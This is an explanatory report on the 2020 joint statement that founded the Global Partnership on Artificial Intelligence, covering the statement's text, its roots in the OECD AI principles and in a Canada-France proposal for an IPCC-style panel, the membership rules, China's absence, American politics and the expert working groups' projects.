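# The June 2020 Joint Statement Founding the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

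## What the joint statement says and where it came from

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body where governments and outside experts work together on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020 with a one-page joint statement. Its secretariat is in Paris at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries. Since July 2024, OECD and GPAI members have formed a single partnership under the GPAI name. As of 2026, it has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

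The founding statement has four paragraphs and two footnotes. Much of its wording predates the partnership, because Canada and France had spent two years promoting a rather different body, a scientific panel for AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) began its statement by listing its founders: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China was not among them. The founders named the new body, with the pronunciation in brackets ("Gee-Pay"), and pledged to support AI that is consistent with "human rights, fundamental freedoms, and our shared democratic values". They referred readers to the OECD Recommendation on AI, a set of principles then a year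 old, instead of spelling out those values themselves. The opening paragraph ends by welcoming other interested countries but does not explain how a country would apply or who would decide.

The statement's second paragraph says that GPAI's purpose is to "guide the responsible development and use of AI". To do so, it will try to bridge the gap between "theory and practice" by supporting research and "applied activities". The founders never defined this gap. Theory probably means principles like the OECD's, of which governments had already produced many, and practice means what ministries and companies do with them. The members' later rules support this reading. In GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), its governing council limited GPAI to applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into effect, left the writing of high-level norms to others, and ruled out work on national defence.

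Experts from industry, civil society, government and academia were to collaborate on four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and "Innovation & Commercialization". The founders added the urgent task of investigating how AI could help countries respond to COVID-19 and recover from it.

The last and longest paragraph describes how the partnership would be run. The OECD would host a secretariat in Paris. Two Centres of Expertise, in Montréal and Paris, would give administrative and research support to the experts' projects and plan an annual meeting called the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary. According to a French launch notice, FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the Paris centre, under the French computing research institute Inria, took innovation and the future of work, and Montréal took the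 other two themes. Canada was to host the first plenary in December 2020. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau opened an inaugural meeting hosted by Canada that month, which was held virtually because of the pandemic, as Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020) reported.

Two footnotes at the bottom of the page in the Japanese government's copy of the statement show that the founders announced the partnership before they had finished setting it up.

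A footnote to the European Union's name reads "Formal accession process ongoing", so one of the fifteen founders had not yet formally joined. Eight months later, on 11 February 2021, the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, asked its delegations whether the European Commission should sign a letter of intent to join (*Signature of the Letter of Intent for the European Union*, 2021). All of them had agreed by 15 February, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2021).

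According to the other footnote, the establishment of the secretariat at the OECD was "currently in its final stages". In its own announcement that day, the OECD (2020) said it expected to complete the arrangements "in the coming days".

### A political declaration

The joint statement is a political declaration and creates no legal obligations. It has no articles, ratification clause, budget or procedure for dealing with a member that fails to keep its commitments. The founders use phrases such as "will support" and "look forward to", and the only commitment with a date is the December plenary.

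In their 2022 rules, the members made explicit what the form of the text had implied, that membership creates no legal rights or duties in domestic or international law. Under the rules, the partnership rests on the "political will, and like-mindedness" of those who take part. The lack of legal duties helps to explain how fifteen quite different governments could agree on a text within weeks of the final go-ahead, but it also means that the statement gives nobody grounds for complaint if a member does nothing.

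### The values the founders borrowed

The founders took their values from the OECD, so most of the statement's ethical content is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's governing council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. A group of more than 50 experts had done the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, according to the National Observer's *42 countries adopt principles artificial intelligence* (2019), and the United States was among those that wanted the text to stress democratic values. The OECD calls the Recommendation the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

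It has two halves. The first consists of five principles, addressed to everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI systems. In their current form they are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
- Respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy counted among them. This applies throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight.
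- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge the result.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that misbehaves.
- Accountability. Developers and operators answer for their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at each stage.

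The second half contains five recommendations for governments. They should invest in AI research and development, including open datasets. They should foster the data, computing power and connectivity that AI relies on. They should shape policy to help new systems move from the laboratory into use, with controlled trials where useful and rules compatible with those of other countries. They should build people's skills and support workers displaced by AI through training and social protection. Finally, they should co-operate internationally on technical standards and comparable statistics, among other things. As part of this co-operation, the OECD asks governments to encourage international initiatives that are open to many kinds of stakeholder and build long-term expertise on AI, a description that fits GPAI fairly well.

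The joint statement is not binding, and neither is the OECD Recommendation from which it takes its values. OECD Decisions are legally binding on members, but Recommendations are political commitments that the countries accepting them (the "Adherents") are expected to do their best to carry out. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD commentary on the principles, defends this approach on the grounds that governments differ in culture and means and can each adapt a non-binding text at a manageable pace. That is a reasonable defence, but the same flexibility lets a government adhere to the Recommendation and change very little.

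The OECD has since revised the Recommendation from which the joint statement borrowed, updating its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and making broader changes on 3 May 2024 with generative AI in mind. The OECD (2024) listed the main additions: ways to override or decommission unsafe systems, attention to misinformation, responsible business conduct, clearer guidance on what to disclose, environmental sustainability, and more compatible rules between countries. By then the Recommendation had 47 Adherents, including the European Union. The joint statement cites the Recommendation without a date or version, so a reader who follows the reference today will find principles somewhat stricter on safety than those of 2020.

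### From climate panel to partnership

The idea came from French President Emmanuel Macron, who proposed an international panel on AI when he presented France's national AI strategy in March 2018. On 7 June 2018, just before that year's summit of the G7 (seven large advanced economies), France and Canada issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), which called for an "international study group" of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, with a small permanent staff, and analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" that governments needed. A task force would work out the details by the end of the year.

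In December 2018 the study group became the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), and the Prime Minister of Canada published its mandate. The name deliberately echoed that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Nicolas Miailhe (2018) argued for the IPCC model that same month in *AI & Global Governance*. Miailhe wrote that AI resembles climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, that the IPCC had supplied the facts on which governments eventually built the Paris Agreement, and that an AI panel could supply similar facts and benchmarks.

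Miailhe acknowledged that critics had found the IPCC imprecise in how it states certainty and insensitive to political and cultural context. Miailhe wanted more scrutiny of "grey literature" (work outside peer-reviewed journals), because much writing about AI appears there and some of it is fear-mongering. The IPCC was also an imperfect model because it gets much of its standing from the United Nations, whereas Canada and France were recruiting through the G7.

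The 2018 mandate tasked IPAI with producing "reports and assessments, at the request of its members", and listed eight sample themes. These included the future of work and responsible AI (paired with human rights), both of which were also themes in 2020, and two data themes that look like precursors of data governance. "Governance, Laws and Justice" was also on the 2018 list but had no working group of its own in 2020. Commercialisation, the fourth 2020 theme, was not among the eight.

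Five months later came a draft founding text, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), dated 16 May 2019. Participants would commit to ten shared values:

1. a human-centric and ethical approach, grounded in human rights;
2. a multistakeholder approach;
3. innovation, growth and well-being;
4. alignment with the United Nations' sustainable development goals;
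5. diversity and inclusion;
6. transparency and openness, including open data and open-source software;
7. trust and accountability;
8. democratic values, processes and institutions;
9. closing digital divides, with particular attention to developing countries and to women and girls;
10. international scientific collaboration.

The drafters conceded that some of these might conflict and left participants to set priorities. They also wanted the whole arrangement reviewed within three years of launch. The accompanying news release, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), reported that the European Union and six countries (Germany, India, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) had expressed interest and that the formal launch would take place at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

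In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, the leaders, joined by those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, "acknowledge" an initiative of Canada and France, but they did not launch it at the summit. They called it by a new name, the Global Partnership on AI, without explaining the change. They also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI, in line with its own Recommendation from three months earlier. At a forum in Paris in October, Macron announced the structure that the founders would adopt in 2020, with two centres and a secretariat at the OECD.

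On 28 May 2020, at a meeting about the pandemic, the science ministers of the G7 (2020) announced plans to share virus data and computing time and declared that they would launch the partnership, with an initial focus that included COVID-19. The United States, which had objected to the project, was the last G7 country to join, according to Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020). The fifteen founders published the joint statement on 15 June.

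### What changed between 2018 and 2020

The source of the values changed most visibly. In June 2018 Canada and France used a single phrase about human rights, inclusion and growth. On 16 May 2019 they published ten values for the panel. Six days later OECD ministers adopted a list that covered much of the same ground, and in June 2020 the founders used the OECD's list. They did not explain the choice, but it was probably because keeping both lists would have been hard to justify and 42 countries, including the United States, already supported the OECD's.

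The substitution removed some detail. The IPAI text had listed the free market, freedom of the press, access to information and space for civil society under democratic values. The OECD's principles cover democratic values more generally and mention neither the press nor the free market. The founding text also drops the three-year review.

The task also changed from producing reports and assessments, as the IPCC does and IPAI was meant to do, to what GPAI's founders called "cutting-edge research and applied activities" and "practical projects". An assessment has authority only if it is thorough and governments accept it as a fair summary of the science, while a project can succeed on a much smaller scale by being useful to someone. Part of the older idea survived in the 2022 terms of reference, in which the members still gave GPAI the role of assessing "scientific, technical and socio-economic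 information" on an objective and open basis, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation". "Adaptation" and "mitigation" are climate-policy terms, and the sentence closely follows the IPCC's definition of its own role.

Canada and France wanted the study group of 2018 to become a "global point of reference" on AI, and they kept the phrase in the mandate of December 2018 and the draft declaration of May 2019. G7 leaders left it out at Biarritz. The founders also left it out of the joint statement, where they credit the OECD with "international AI policy leadership" and give GPAI the job of strengthening the evidence for it. This was a large retreat for a project that began as the IPCC of AI. Four years later, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, described the OECD's own principles as "a global reference point for AI policymaking".

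In June 2018 Canada and France wrote of AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". The same words recur in the IPAI mandate, at Biarritz and, with an added comma, in the second paragraph of the joint statement. The founders copied most of the values clause in the statement's first paragraph from the G7 science ministers' declaration of 28 May 2020 and added the reference to the OECD Recommendation.

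## Who signed, who did not, and the test of shared values

Fifteen founders signed that clause about democratic values. Seven were the G7 countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia and South Korea also belonged to the OECD, so twelve of its 37 members at the time took part. The other three founders were India and Singapore, which were not OECD members, and the European Union.

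Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* describes two of the fifteen founding members, India and the United States, as "keenly sought and hard-won". Joanna Bryson was herself one of GPAI's first experts, nominated by Germany. The American case is better documented, and the terms on which the United States joined limited what GPAI could do afterwards.

### How the United States came to join

WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that by January 2020 the other six G7 members had agreed to the partnership and only the United States was holding out. The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that officials also feared harm to American technology companies, although GPAI's recommendations would not be binding and it would have no power over private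 firms. The dispute was over what a new body might do with the shared values. The administration had no obvious disagreement with the values themselves, since it already backed the OECD's principles.

Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs, told WIRED that month that Western countries would "need to set up some rules that must be common" if they did not want a Chinese model, in which governments use AI to control their populations.

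The reversal came in late May 2020. On the 27th, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) reproduces its opening. Kratsios wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish people who criticised its handling of the pandemic, and that nations faced "a stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail. He said the G7's technology ministers would therefore launch GPAI the next day, "together with other democratic countries". They did so on 28 May at a virtual meeting that Kratsios helped to lead. In a Bloomberg interview carried in the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements,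 but called this one important as a check on China.

China was only part of the explanation. Kratsios told the Associated Press, in a story carried by LatestLY, that a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope had made it acceptable. "We worked very hard to make it clear", he said, that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". So Cédric O's argument about China prevailed, but GPAI would not set the common rules he had concluded democracies needed.

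The two parts of the American position are hard to reconcile. In the same interview, Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, but a partnership that sets no standards can't do much about that. It can produce research and tools that make the democratic approach more attractive, which is roughly how GPAI's first experts understood their job, according to Backovsky and Bryson.

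GPAI's rules also include the American condition. Backovsky and Bryson write that the Trump administration demanded the sentence in the terms of reference that rules out work on high-level norms. They rely partly on private conversations, but the claim matches what Kratsios said in public. The sentence is still in the version members approved in November 2022, nearly two years after Trump left office.

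Lynn Parker, Kratsios's deputy, called GPAI "a good counter to China", but Backovsky and Bryson report that at least a few of the experts involved thought its real purpose was to help governments deal with large technology companies, which knew far more about AI than the governments did.

### The admission test

The members later wrote the admission procedure that the joint statement lacked. Under the 2022 terms of reference of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an applicant sent a letter of intent to the secretariat and confirmed that it accepted the shared values. It could do this in either of two ways:

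- by adhering to the OECD Recommendation on AI;
- by endorsing Annex A of the terms of reference, which copies the Recommendation's five principles and five policy recommendations word for word from the 2019 text.

The second option matters even though the words are the same, because adherence is a formal act towards the OECD, which reports on how Adherents carry out the Recommendation, and some governments, including founders, had not taken that step. The OECD (2024) listed eight Adherents from outside the OECD as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. India and the European Union were not among them, so neither can have been an Adherent in June 2020. Singapore was on the list but probably had not yet adhered in June 2020, because it was not among the 42 countries that signed up in May 2019. At least two of the fifteen founders therefore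 issued a statement based on an instrument they had not accepted, and Annex A probably exists for governments in that position.

Applicants first had to endorse the shared values. GPAI's Executive Council, made up of officials from every member, then assessed the applicant's commitment to those values and to responsible AI, how active it had been in promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and the level of AI expertise in its region. The council made a recommendation to the members' ministers, who decided. They voted only if a member objected, and admission then required a two-thirds majority. A simple majority could open a review of an existing member, and a two-thirds majority could then expel it if it had failed to live up to the values. All fifteen founders are still members.

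To make the assessment more consistent, a subcommittee used GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) to give applicants a form to follow in their letters. The form asks for five years of government spending on AI research, for example, and for the laws on digital surveillance and online content restrictions, in at most 150 words. Because governments would be describing themselves, the subcommittee added a shortlist of outside measures. For freedom and democracy it chose Freedom House's Global Freedom Score, the V-Dem dataset and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. It also listed an index of AI surveillance, an index of efforts to reduce inequality and several indices of technical strength. These measures could have been a much harder test than signing a statement of democratic values, since a government can't easily change its Freedom House score, but the subcommittee set no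 minimum score for any of them.

In practice the members seem to have wanted unanimity. Backovsky and Bryson write that at the Tokyo meeting in November 2022, members spent "an inordinate amount of time" trying to persuade one member to accept the application of an "important nascent democracy", and failed. Backovsky and Bryson name neither country. Under a two-thirds rule the others could have outvoted the objector, so either the rule did not yet apply or nobody wanted to use it.

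Since GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024, the rules have required what happened in Tokyo. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, existing members must agree to each newcomer by consensus, which gives each member a veto. Newcomers must adhere to the Recommendation itself, in its stricter 2024 text, and can no longer rely on Annex A. They must also show that they promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay EUR 20,000 a year.

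### From fifteen members to forty-seven

Published membership figures are easy to misread because the early ones count the European Union as a member and the later ones usually leave it out. The table gives totals with and without the EU.

| Date | Countries | Including the EU |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | 15 |
| Early 2021 | 18 | 19 |
| End of 2021 | 24 | 25 |
| End of 2022 | 28 | 29 |
| July 2024 | 44 | 45 |
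| February 2026 | 46 | 47 |

The early 2021 figure comes from Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence* and the last two rows from the OECD.

GPAI's membership jumped in 2024 because the OECD's whole membership came in, not because of the admission test. This added sixteen OECD countries that had never joined GPAI, such as Chile, Norway and Switzerland. The six members from outside the OECD were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. India, Senegal and Serbia were not Adherents at the end of 2023, even though India chaired GPAI in 2024 and hosted the summit that announced the merger.

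Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since, both in February 2026. Malta is a small EU democracy that had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023, so its admission is little evidence of how strict the test is.

Saudi Arabia approached GPAI in steps, through the OECD. In September 2024 the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) signed a memorandum with the OECD on monitoring AI incidents in the Middle East, a region with little data on them. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia adhered to the OECD Recommendation on AI, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported on 21 February 2026 that the country had joined GPAI. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the kingdom was the first Arab member. By then Saudi Arabia had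 submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI policy database, the third-highest number of any country, as Zawya (2026) reported.

Saudi Arabia formally met the requirements. It is also an absolute monarchy that Freedom House rates "Not Free", and it would have done badly on the democracy measures in the 2021 shortlist. The OECD's current conditions omit those measures but still mention human rights. Under the consensus rule, no member can have blocked the application, including those that wrote the phrase "our shared democratic values". The test now appears to concern a government's AI policy and its willingness to sign the principles, and hardly at all how it governs.

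A respectable argument for running the partnership that way is that a government inside it at least reports its policies and incidents to the others, which a government outside need not do. The founders were never strict about democracy. Backovsky and Bryson recall that talk of liberal democracy faded quickly inside GPAI as Singapore took a leading role and brought expertise in digital government. This looseness about democracy makes it harder to explain China's absence by values alone.

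### China's absence

There is no public record that the founders invited China or that China applied. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group*, published when the statement came out, noted China's absence but mentioned no invitation or application. Two weeks earlier, Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) had suggested that the United States joined for fear of leaving China too much influence "in the group". That explanation makes sense only if someone expected China to be a member, and nothing else from the time suggests that anyone did.

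China had already accepted much of the OECD Recommendation. In June 2019, a month after OECD ministers adopted it, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from it, according to the OECD. China's own ethical principles for AI also align with Western ones "in material ways", according to Brookings. Unlike GPAI, the G20 has no admission test. A Chinese application to GPAI in 2021 would have raised questions about surveillance and human rights, and today it would need US consent.

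People who favour a club of democracies argue that it could get more done than a wider group and that it would keep China from setting the rules. Brookings argued in early 2021 that the presence of China and Russia limits how far the G20 can drive cooperation on AI, and that the United States should start with like-minded partners and build outward. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a Washington conference in 2021 that "we can't let China write the rules around AI", as Fromer and Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. At the June 2026 G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, called for an American-led coalition on AI rules, according to press reports collected by NEXTA.

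Backovsky and Bryson argue instead that if China's AI policy was the main worry, a G20-style body would have been a better place to address it than one built around the G7. They write that China's competence in AI earns it treatment as a potential partner, and that its systems affect people everywhere. They also point to nuclear weapons. Despite their rivalry, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency early in the Cold War and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, partly in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964. But China did not join the treaty until 1992, so the example supports their argument less than it seems to. It suggests that a group without China can start a global regime, provided that China eventually joins.

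The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Brookings also warned against excluding China completely, and suggested that Washington and Beijing discuss norms for military AI. Experts from friendly countries can build a useful tool or dataset without China, and shared values probably make that easier. Rules for the most capable AI systems are harder to make work without China, because a country that develops such systems can ignore rules it hasn't joined. GPAI was meant for practical projects, and its members had given up rule-making, largely at American insistence. China's absence therefore weakened GPAI less than it would have weakened a regulator. But because GPAI didn't make rules, it did little to address Raimondo's worry about who writes them.

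### China's own organisation

China has since set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes both cooperation and "global governance" of AI, which GPAI's members declined to take on. The ministry's summary refers to a "people-centered principle" but does not mention democracy or human rights.

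TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brazil and Serbia, which are members of GPAI, also signed, so a country can evidently belong to both. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

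Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The agreement had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify it, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. The organisation was not yet fully operating. It has almost as many members as GPAI, mostly developing countries that GPAI has hardly reached, but it has produced no work so far.

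China and the United States have agreed on other AI texts, but only very general ones. *US and EU dont agree on AI rules* (2024) recounts that both signed the declaration of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, as well as the G20 principles. Courthouse News counted 28 countries behind the Bletchley text, which called for safe and responsible development. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States refused. Gizmodo reported that Vice President JD Vance warned there that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". In July 2026 the two governments presented rival approaches at a UN dialogue on AI while preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump.

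### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Trump's return to office in 2025 put American membership of GPAI in some doubt. Kratsios also returned, as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At the United Nations in September 2025, he said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

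On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists all 66, including the Freedom Online Coalition, the United Nations University and the IPCC, which was GPAI's original model. It does not include GPAI or the OECD, and the OECD still lists the United States as a GPAI member.

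Trump gave no reasons for sparing particular organisations, and wrote that the review was continuing. Still, the outcome is consistent with what Kratsios said in 2020. He had made sure that GPAI would not set standards or make policy, so the administration had little to object to in it six years later.

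## The expert working groups and what they produced

GPAI could achieve results only through its experts' projects, since standards and policy were ruled out. Each of the four themes in the joint statement became a working group. A November 2020 presentation also lists a subgroup on AI and pandemic response (GPAI, 2020). The Montréal centre (CEIMIA, from its French initials) and Inria's centre in Paris each supported two groups.

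### The experts and their time

GPAI had between 100 and 150 experts in late 2021, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). They came from universities, companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and served three-year terms as individuals. At first governments chose them, but in 2021 GPAI also admitted 15 self-nominated experts after a competition run by the two centres. GPAI's 2022 terms of reference let each member nominate up to three experts and capped the total at six per member, so up to half the places could go to people without a government nomination.

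GPAI asked each expert for about six to eight unpaid hours a month, and experts had to find their own travel funding. Even with 150 experts, that comes to 900 to 1,200 hours a month, roughly the work of six or seven full-time staff spread over four groups. This helps explain why the experts often steered a project while a think tank or research institute did much of the work.

### From proposal to published report

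Under the 2022 rules, the country next in line to chair GPAI proposed the year's themes, drawing on the experts' suggestions. The members' ministers approved the themes, and the working groups then proposed projects. A steering committee of six government representatives and six experts turned the proposals into a work plan, which the Executive Council had to approve.

At least three experts led each project. They sent drafts or progress reports to the governments for comment, but only the project leads approved the final text, and all of them had to agree. The report then went to the full body of experts for review and on to the GPAI Council, with a disclaimer about whose views it contained. This gave experts a good deal of freedom, but no minister had to say whether their government agreed with a report or would act on it.

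Governments had firmer control over funding. Projects could draw on a common pool or on outside contributions through the centres. The centres had to tell the members in advance about any significant outside collaboration, and any single member could block it by objecting.

The rules barred the groups from working on national defence and on high-level norms and policy. The second ban is harder to apply than the first, because the rules also allowed "practical recommendations" on how to use AI in line with the OECD's principles, and a recommendation to a government about AI is usually policy advice. In 2021, for example, GPAI's experts advised governments to change how they pay for new medicines.

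### The COVID-19 promise

That advice came from the pandemic subgroup, which began work in August 2020. Its co-chairs were Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Paul Suetens, a professor emeritus at KU Leuven in Belgium. GPAI's *Ai & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) lists 21 members, of whom 13 were academics and six were women. Most had technical backgrounds. The subgroup acknowledged that it needed more women and more people from the Global South.

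To find out what already existed, the subgroup hired The Future Society, a think tank co-founded by Nicolas Miailhe, who had argued in 2018 for an IPCC-style panel. The researchers had about seven weeks. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*, they scored 84 AI tools and studied the 36 most promising more closely.

Many of the obstacles they found had little to do with algorithms. Developers of AI for reading CT scans complained that they had to report to the US Food and Drug Administration each time they retrained a system on new data. Their tools relied heavily on images from American and European patients. In Canada, a contact-tracing app called COVI faced public distrust. The makers of a Mexican tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from scans could not convince local hospitals that it would save clinicians work.

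The Future Society recommended a global framework for governing health data, a central portal for pandemic research, work on public acceptance of AI tools and vaccines, and task forces for urgent problems. Thirteen of the 21 members answered a survey on these ideas. The subgroup then chose three priorities: the data framework, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct support for projects that might bring quick relief.

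It took these plans to GPAI's first summit, held online on 3 and 4 December 2020. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a subgroup member from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, chaired a discussion of the pandemic work, according to CSER's *GPAI AI and Pandemic Response report and video* (2020). Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau opened the GPAI Council's first meeting on the second day, and UNESCO became an observer, as India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* reported. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined the founders.

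The subgroup spent 2021 on two projects. For the first, The Future Society built a new catalogue of 66 AI systems, which the subgroup narrowed to 26 and then to 11 candidates for partnership (GPAI, *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group*, 2021). One system detected COVID-19 in chest scans, another gave people a daily risk score for ordinary activities, and a third tracked hospital occupancy across the United States and suggested where to transfer patients. The subgroup planned to interview the developers and choose one to three systems to support in 2022.

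The second project was a roadmap for using AI to discover drugs. Oh led it with Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal AI researcher and an early co-chair of the responsible AI group. They argue that the market gives companies little reason to develop some drugs that the public badly needs, such as new antibiotics. AI could make the search cheaper, but it needs a lot of data, and companies keep their data secret. Patents don't cover such data and copyright protects it poorly, so a company that shares it loses an advantage and gets little in return.

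The roadmap's seven recommendations follow from this. Governments should pay for open academic research and datasets, and for training in AI. They should share the cost of turning prototypes into drugs and reward good results, on condition that companies share more data and keep prices down in poorer countries. They should also provide incentives for clinical trials of promising drugs that would not repay the cost of a trial. The experts wanted countries to coordinate this work through a permanent non-profit organisation and called for more research on incentives for sharing data.

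It is hard to find a government that adopted the roadmap, or a hospital that adopted one of the 11 tools because of GPAI. The founders had promised only to investigate how AI could help with COVID-19, however, and the subgroup did that. The later work was more modest. CEIMIA's *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health* describes an online directory and the need for expert validation of AI tools. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) lists a validation mechanism for public health tools among the results of the year to March 2024. The World Health Organization had declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, so the mechanism was more useful for a future pandemic than for COVID-19.

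### Projects from the four groups

The responsible AI group's work on climate change led to one of the more tangible results. Its experts had argued that AI could help to run power grids more efficiently and cut emissions, but that researchers lacked usable energy data. CEIMIA and the Centre for AI and Climate then built Weave, an open data platform, with more than £1.2 million from the British government. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025) reports that Weave holds over two billion smart-meter readings from more than two million British homes, and calls it the world's largest open dataset of its kind. People in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it, and the British prime minister's office used it at a hackathon.

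One of the data governance group's projects was on data justice, which concerns who benefits from the collection and use of data and who is harmed by it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London worked with 12 partner organisations in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. They organised their findings under six headings (power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge) and wrote guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. Britain gave C$3.3 million for this project and for work on data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf. Singapore paid C$1.5 million for a demonstration of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data without exposing the personal details in it.

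In *AI for Fair Work*, the future of work group and Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute, drew up ten principles for employers that use AI. These include decent pay and conditions, explanations of automated decisions, safety and a collective voice for workers. The principles are more concrete than the OECD's because they concern one setting and name the people responsible. Still, it is odd that the partnership produced ten more principles when it had left the writing of norms to others.

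The innovation and commercialisation group studied why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. It designed a web portal where a company could assess how ready it was, see examples from similar firms and find suppliers. The portal is much closer to the "applied activities" in the joint statement, although it only helps if companies know about it and somebody keeps it up to date.

### Did the groups bridge theory and practice?

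Most of the available figures come from CEIMIA and cover its own projects as well as GPAI's. By March 2024 it had supported 28 projects with 50 deliverables, 34 of which it classed as "real-world, applied". A year later it counted 87 outputs since 2021 and said that more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted them. The count of organisations warrants some caution because it combines those that tried a tool once with those that rely on it.

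The joint statement promised collaboration across sectors, but CEIMIA reports that only 44% of its projects since 2021 had what it considers a balanced mix of partners. The share rose to 54% in 2024–25.

Funding is probably better evidence of demand than the number of reports. By March 2024, CEIMIA had invested more than C$3.5 million of seed money and attracted over C$7.7 million from others. About four-fifths of the contributions it itemises came from Britain and Singapore. Those two governments evidently thought some of the work was worth funding, but they were only two of GPAI's 29 members at the time.

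The process also gave officials few chances to shape projects around their own problems. GPAI did not hold its first innovation workshop, where governments and experts plan projects together, until September 2023. Nearly 110 people, including 59 government delegates from 18 countries and 19 GPAI experts, met in Montréal to work on generative AI and the environment. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) announced another workshop in May 2026, two years after GPAI merged its experts with the OECD's.

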